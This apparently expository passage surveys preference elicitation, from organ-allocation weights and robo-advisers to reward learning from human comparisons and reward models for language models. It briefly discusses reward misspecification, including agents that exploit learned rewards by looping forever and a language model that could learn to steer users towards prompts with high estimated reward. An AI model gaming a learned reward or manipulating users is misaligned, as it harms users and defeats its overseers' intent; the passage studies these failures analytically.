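Most of this improvement didn't depend on asking anyone about their preferences, since the simple rule uses no elicited weights and still accounts for 0.122 of the 0.133 gain in utility. The trained policy also beats the current one on every measure except distance, so anyone who puts little weight on distance should prefer it. The elicited weights matter more in choosing between the trained policy and the simple rule, because the trained policy yields about a tenth of a year less life per donor but gives transplants to more patients from disadvantaged communities and more hard-to-match patients.

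People also disagreed a lot about the weights, which the averages don't show. The weight on survival had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the weight on patients who are hard to match had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Patients, surgeons and donors' families might produce a different average from people in academic communities.

The utility function also leaves out attitudes to risk, because it is a weighted sum of results that the questions presented as certain. A policy that gains 9 years per donor in one period and 11 in the next scores the same as one that gains 10 in both. People who care about avoiding bad periods would also need to answer questions about gambles.

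### Robo-advisers

Attitudes to risk are central to robo-advisers, online services that recommend investments with little human involvement. Many of their models use a single number to represent how much return a user would give up to reduce risk. Chen and Liu (2024), in *A Robo-Advisor System*, instead estimated a whole utility curve for money from choices between gambles.

The system starts with ten gambles that earlier users have rated. It selects the pairs that best predict how people's ratings differ, so that a short questionnaire reveals as much as possible. In simulations with 20 questions, the estimated utility curve was about 27% closer to the true one than with randomly selected pairs. Once a user has chosen between the gambles in each pair, the system finds the curves that fit all her choices, assuming she makes no mistakes and is never risk-seeking.

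Many utility curves usually fit the comparisons, so Chen and Liu pick three. The pessimistic curve gives the lowest expected utility to a benchmark gamble, the optimistic curve gives the highest, and the neutral curve lies midway between them. The system uses one of these curves to find the mix of investments that would have had the highest expected utility on past returns.

Chen and Liu asked 60 people eight questions and measured how far each person's curve bends away from a straight line. The measure is 0 for someone indifferent to risk and approaches 1 for someone extremely averse to it.

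| Average of the curves | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Neutral | 0.490 | 0.412 |
| Optimistic | 0.962 | 0.814 |

The neutral curves suggest that the women were more cautious than the men, and the difference was statistically significant. But the gap between the pessimistic and optimistic curves is far larger. On average, the eight answers are compatible with almost no risk aversion and with almost as much as the measure allows. The neutral averages are the midpoints, so they reflect the method for choosing a curve more than the people's attitudes to risk. The gap is wide partly because the measure covers every amount up to the largest prize, and the questions reveal little about some of that range.

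Some of the questions also use very small probabilities, which people tend to overweight. One offers a choice between ¥800 in cash and a 0.1% chance of ¥1,000,000. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, a 0.1% chance gets a weight of about 1.4%, or 14 times its true value. Someone who chooses the gamble may look comfortable with risk only because she overweights the chance of winning.

To test the recommended portfolios, Chen and Liu simulated a user with a known utility function who answered 15 questions. The system invested 10,000 units of money in five funds covering energy, technology, gold, government bonds and the US dollar. It put no more than 40% in any one fund and revised the mix every seven days between 2017 and 2023. The portfolios based on the three estimated curves grew almost exactly like the one based on the true curve. All of them returned about as much as a fund tracking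 the S&P 500 index of American shares, with less volatility.

This was an easy test, because the simulated user hardly minded risk at that scale. Under her utility function, an even chance of gaining or losing 1,000 is only about as bad as losing 5 for certain. She would mostly want the highest average return, and many different utility curves would lead to similar portfolios. A more cautious user would better test whether a few questions can find the right mix. Chen and colleagues have since built a robo-adviser that chooses each question based on the previous answers, and report that it outperforms earlier elicitation methods in preliminary simulations.

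### Preference-robust optimisation

When many utility functions fit the answers, the analyst can also avoid picking one. Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, describe an argument by Armbruster and Delage that relying on a single fitted curve is risky, because other plausible curves close to it may favour a different action. Armbruster and Delage proposed keeping every function that fits and choosing the action with the best worst case:

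choose the action a that maximises the minimum of EU(a, u), over every utility function u that fits the answers

Preference-robust optimisation chooses the action with the best worst case across a set of possible utility functions. Answers to pairwise comparisons narrow this set, and general facts about the person, such as an aversion to risk over gains, can narrow it further. If the utility curves consist of straight pieces, each answer is a linear constraint and the analyst can find an action's worst case by linear programming. The worst-case curve can differ between actions. Chen and Liu's pessimistic curve is a simpler substitute, because the system applies the worst-case curve for one benchmark gamble to every portfolio.

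The rule protects the decision maker only if the true utility function is in the set, and a mistaken answer can exclude it. The rule is also cautious only about which utilities are correct, so it can still recommend an action with a risky outcome. Suppose the farmer's answers leave two possibilities for millet, utilities of 0.6 and 0.5 or utilities of 0.8 and 0.7. Millet's lowest expected utility is then 0.56, while rice's is 0.60 in either case, so the rule recommends rice, even though it has a 40% chance of failing.

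That recommendation also depends on the scale. The table below, which is our own calculation, compares the usual scale with one on which wet-year millet has a utility of 1. A failed rice crop has a utility of 0 on both.

| | Expected utility of rice | Expected utility of millet |
|---|---|---|
| Best harvest set to 1, millet at 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Best harvest set to 1, millet at 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
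| Wet-year millet set to 1, first possibility | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Wet-year millet set to 1, second possibility | 0.75 | 0.95 |

On the new scale, the worst case is 0.75 for rice and 0.93 for millet, so the rule recommends millet, even though the farmer's preferences haven't changed. Rescaling doesn't affect the choice under either utility function by itself, but dividing one function by 0.6 and the other by 0.8 changes how they compare. Minimax regret recommends millet on both scales here, but it also compares amounts of utility across functions, so rescaling can reverse its recommendation in other cases.

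An analyst who uses the worst case therefore needs a reason for the choice of zero and unit, for example that the difference between two outcomes matters about equally under every plausible function. The analyst doesn't need such a reason when one action has the highest expected utility under every function that fits, because that result holds on any scale. When no action does, as with these two possibilities, the farmer would learn which crop to plant by answering one more question about wet-year millet.

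## What changes when actions are taken in sequence?

Choosing a crop is a single decision with a single result, but growing it takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the farmer makes the next. Opening a sluice today takes a morning's work but lets her plant tomorrow. An action's value therefore includes both its immediate effects and what it makes possible later, and a respondent who compares two actions may have either in mind.

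### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the number the decision maker receives for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

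Suppose the farmer has one plot left to plant with rice, and the plot is dry. In this example, each action has only one possible result.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Rest | 0 | Dry |
| Dry | Open the sluice | −1 | Wet |
| Wet | Keep the sluice open | −1 | Wet |
| Wet | Plant | 5 | Finished |

The return of a path is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

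return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, opening the sluice and then planting has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Resting for a day first reduces this to 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value in a state is the expected return from following it onward from that state, and the best policy is the one with the highest value. The farmer's best policy is to open the sluice when the plot is dry and plant when it is wet.

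The return is a utility function for whole paths. It adds up the rewards from each day, just as an additive utility function adds up the values of attributes. It can't represent the preferences of a farmer who minds two hard days in a row more than two separate ones, unless the state also records what she did the day before.

If an analyst asks the farmer whether she would rather open the sluice or rest, she will probably say open it. She dislikes the work, which has a reward of −1 against 0 for resting, but she is thinking of the planting that follows, so she compares 3.5 with 3.15. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier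 ice cream in the second, but her choice is the same in both.

### Asking about single rewards

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) proposed eliciting the reward function only as far as the decision requires. The analyst starts with an upper and a lower bound on each reward. The recommended policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret. A policy's maximum regret is the most it could lose, compared with the best policy, under any rewards within the bounds.

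The calculation relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards:

value = Σ f(s, a) × R(s, a), summed over every state–action pair

Here f(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Opening the sluice and then planting gives a weight of 1 to the first reward and 0.9 to the second. The computer finds a policy that does well under a short list of possible reward functions, then searches for the reward function and rival policy for which it falls furthest behind the rival. It adds these to the list and repeats until it can't find a worse case.

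The analyst asks whether one reward is at least b, the midpoint of its bounds. The respondent doesn't have to name a number, because the analyst can turn the question into a standard gamble. For each reward, the analyst multiplies the gap between its bounds by its weight f(s, a), under either the recommended policy or the rival, and asks about the reward with the largest product. Suppose the reward for planting is between 3 and 7, with weight 0.9, and the reward for opening the sluice is between −2 and 0, with weight 1. The products are 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 and 2 × 1 = 2, so the analyst asks about planting first. If neither policy ever keeps the sluice open on a wet plot, the reward for doing so has weight 0 and the analyst doesn't ask about it.

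Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, so 50 rewards. The maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already close to the best after fewer than 50, but the analyst needed the remaining questions to prove it. At the end, the bounds still had 68% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest gap cut the total width to 16% but reduced regret more slowly.

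A larger test, with 900 state–action pairs, involved sharing computing resources between two servers. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. A version that chose policies and questions by their worst-case value asked about 68% of the pairs.

The simulated respondents in these tests never made mistakes and always knew their immediate rewards. A real farmer may say that opening the sluice is worth a lot because she is thinking of the rice rather than the immediate reward. Regan and Boutilier recognised this problem but did not solve it. They suggested that comparing whole policies would separate reward from long-term value, though such comparisons would be demanding. They also suggested that comparing paths might help.

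### Comparing stretches of behaviour

Comparisons of paths became prominent with Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, and asked which was better. Their model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the summed rewards of the clips:

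P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2))

A neural network estimates the reward of each step, and the researchers adjust it until the predicted probabilities of people preferring each clip fit their answers. As the program learns to maximize the estimated reward, it produces new clips for people to compare. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is much better.

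With 700 human answers per task, the programs did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as programs trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed. Each answer took three to five seconds. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 answers in under an hour, although nobody had a formula for rewarding a backflip.

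Clips worked better than single frames, which would have required many more comparisons for the same result. When all the answers came from the start of training, the network learned only part of the true reward. As a result, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, so its rallies went on endlessly.

### Different rewards with the same answers

The sum of the rewards along a path doesn't show how much each step contributed. Suppose the farmer compares two paths that both start on the dry plot. On one she opens the sluice and then plants, and on the other she rests for two days. The table gives three reward functions, each of which assigns the same reward to opening the sluice as to keeping it open. The last column uses a discount factor of 0.9.

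| | Sluice | Plant | Rest | Difference between the two sums | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | Open the sluice, then plant |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Keep the sluice open forever |
| Third | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 | Rest forever |

All three functions predict that she will choose the first path 98% of the time, so her answers to this question can't distinguish them. But under the second function, keeping the sluice open forever has a return of 30, while planting as soon as possible has a return of 3.9, so a program trained on that function would never plant the rice.

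If she compares summed rewards, another question can rule out the second function. Opening the sluice and keeping it open for another day gives a total reward of −2 under the first function and 6 under the second, compared with 0 for resting.

The third function is harder to rule out. It adds 1 to every reward in the first function, which raises the sums of any two equally long paths by the same amount, so comparing such paths can't reveal the change. The change matters here because planting ends the problem, so a farmer who earns 1 for every day of rest does better by never planting. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing early endings from their tasks.

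Some changes to a reward function never affect the best policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Adding a constant is safe if all paths are equally long or go on forever. A third kind, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the wet plot has a potential of 4, and the dry plot and the finished state have 0. Opening the sluice then earns −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, and planting earns 5 − 4 = 1. These rewards look like the second function's, but the return from opening the sluice and planting is 2.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.5, the same as before. Keeping the sluice open earns −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −1.4 a day, so the farmer can't collect the bonus repeatedly.

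In general, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Over a complete path, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based additions are the only ones guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged when nothing is known about the rest of the problem.

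### Return or regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They call this shortfall regret. It differs from the regret in Regan and Boutilier's method, which comes from not knowing the rewards. For one step it is:

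regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

V*(s) is the value of following the best policy from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and following the best policy afterwards. The regret of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The regret of a path is the sum of the regrets of its steps, and people tend to choose the path with less regret.

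Consider a robot that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One path goes two steps towards the goal and another goes two steps away. Both have a return of −2, so the return model predicts that people will choose each path equally often. The first path has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because it wastes two steps and takes two more to undo them. Most people would surely prefer the first.

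Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 answers from 50 people. The participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50 and most moves cost a dollar or two. They then compared pairs of short routes. The regret model had a clear but modest advantage in predicting their answers, assigning them an average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the return model and 50% for guessing (geometric means, calculated from the reported losses). When used for training, both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more. With fewer answers, the regret model did so more often.

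The regret model can also reveal attitudes to gambles that comparisons of results miss. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one is equally likely to win or to lose 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, someone who compares results without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. Someone who judges decisions prefers the risky action if the win is worth 11, even on the path where it loses. But she must already know which action is best, and people often seek help because they don't know.

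Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the regret model also requires her beliefs about the world to be correct. Suppose she wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right, and wrongly believes that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right. She therefore prefers the path to the left. If a computer fits the regret model using the true map, it will infer that she values something on the left.

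Their alternative sums the rewards along the path, then adds the future reward she expects from its last state. The computer estimates the rewards and the expectations separately, so her mistake about the map affects only the expectations. They prove that this recovers her goals if her choices between paths match her preferences between the complete futures she imagines. They tested the method on simulated choices. Knox and colleagues' experiment can't be used to choose between the two accounts, because the result of every move was certain and the participants knew the rules.

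People may not have one fixed way of comparing paths. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught all participants the same rewards, then tried to change how they used those rewards to compare paths. Showing people each path's return or regret, or training them to calculate it, moved their answers significantly towards that measure. Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards return, but asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

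People trained to use return in one game kept using it in a new one, but training in regret did not carry over, perhaps because it was tiring. Yet in the new game, the regret model fit untrained people's choices better than the return model fit the choices of people trained in return. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

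### Mistaking means for ends

If people judge paths by regret but an analyst assumes they judge by summed rewards, the network fitted to their choices learns the negative of regret, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. The advantage is the true reward with potential-based shaping, where each state's potential is its best value V*, so an exact estimate of the advantage would preserve the best policy.

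Two problems remain. The fit leaves a constant undetermined, and adding 1 to each of the farmer's advantages would again make resting forever the best policy. The advantages also depend on the circumstances in which she judged the steps. If she later installs a pump, the old advantages no longer show the best action, even if her rewards stay the same.

The consequences are worse when the network learns the value of a state as if it were a reward for being there. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens when people compare single steps from the same state and take expected future rewards into account, while the fitted reward depends only on the state reached. Unlike shaping, this fitted reward doesn't subtract the value of the previous state, so the program keeps earning reward by staying in a valuable state.

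Their example has three states, which we can picture as waiting for rain, transplanting seedlings and harvesting. Suppose rain comes on 1% of days, transplanting costs 1 and a harvest earns 100. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and earns 99, or 0.97 a day. Now suppose the fitted reward for transplanting is 5 instead of −1. By that measure, a program earns 5 a day by transplanting forever, but only about 1.03 a day by completing the cycle. Transplanting forever would actually lose 1 a day, the worst result possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of value and reward leads to this result if the harvest is valuable enough and rain is rare enough. The proof covers only this example, but they expect similar failures wherever a program can easily stay at a useful step and can rarely repeat the final reward.

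Zilberstein and colleagues avoid the problem by asking about the long-run results of a transplant policy rather than which patient should come first. Their approach requires a simulator that can predict each policy's results.

### Reward models for language models

The same fitting method became a standard part of training language models. The prompt is the state, the reply is the action, and the path is a single step. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to assign each reply a reward so that the difference between the two rewards predicts people's choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce replies with higher estimated reward. OpenAI used its 2022 rankings of replies to train a reward model for this purpose.

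With only one step, return and regret give the same predictions. A reply's regret is the reward of the best possible reply minus its own, and the best reply's reward cancels out when two replies are compared. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language-model training with human feedback uses single-step decisions. They expect the difference between return and regret to matter more in longer tasks, where an early action affects what the model can do later.

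Comparisons between replies to the same prompt don't determine how rewards compare across prompts, since adding 10 to the reward of every reply to one prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless in a single step, but in a conversation a model's reply influences what the user says next. A model maximising total reward could learn to steer users towards prompts where the estimated rewards happen to be high.

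People's answers depend on the setting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. They also cite a 2025 study showing that people differ in how they interpret the principles they are asked to apply. On this evidence, collecting comparisons is more like running a survey than measuring fixed preferences.

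### Pooling people who disagree

A reward model usually combines answers from many people. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) explain in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that the datasets typically don't record who gave which answer, and that fitting the model treats disagreement as noise. A 60–40 split between two replies could mean that everyone slightly prefers the same one and sometimes errs, or that two groups firmly disagree.

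The pooled scores don't necessarily reflect average utility either. Suppose reply A gives 60 people 1 unit more utility each than reply B, but gives the other 40 people 3 units less each. If everyone always picks the reply that is better for them, A's Bradley–Terry score is 0.41 higher than B's, although A is worse by 0.6 units on average. Ge and colleagues also cite a proof that the standard procedure can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement not to choose an option when another is better for everyone.

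They study what an analyst could learn by choosing questions more carefully. In their model, each person's utility is a weighted sum of a reply's features. One comparison per person is enough to find the average weights if the pairs are suitably varied across people, but it isn't enough to find how much the weights differ from person to person.

Suppose that in one group, half the people want long replies, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In a second group, half want formal replies, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Any pair of replies that differs in both length and formality splits either group evenly, so we can't tell the groups apart from one answer per person.

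Two answers per person can distinguish the two groups. Suppose everyone compares a long formal reply with a short informal one, then a long informal reply with a short formal one. People in the first group choose the long reply both times or the short reply both times, while people in the second group choose one long reply and one short one. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, as is one comparison if people also indicate whether their preference is strong. Where people already answer several questions, recording which answers came from the same person would preserve information that pooling discards.

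An analyst who knows the distribution can take inequality into account. One rule that Ge and colleagues consider is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average utility. Suppose one reply is worth 0.5 to everyone, and another is worth 1.2 to half the users and nothing to the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.6, but subtracting half the standard deviation reduces it to 0.3, below the first reply's 0.5. Another rule is to choose several replies so that each user can have the one they like best.

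These results are mathematical, and Ge and colleagues assume that the analyst can find a pair of replies that differ in any desired combination of features. They also assume that everyone's set of weights has the same overall size, which determines how strongly one person's preferences count against another's. The analyst can't learn that relative strength from pairwise choices, however many questions each person answers.
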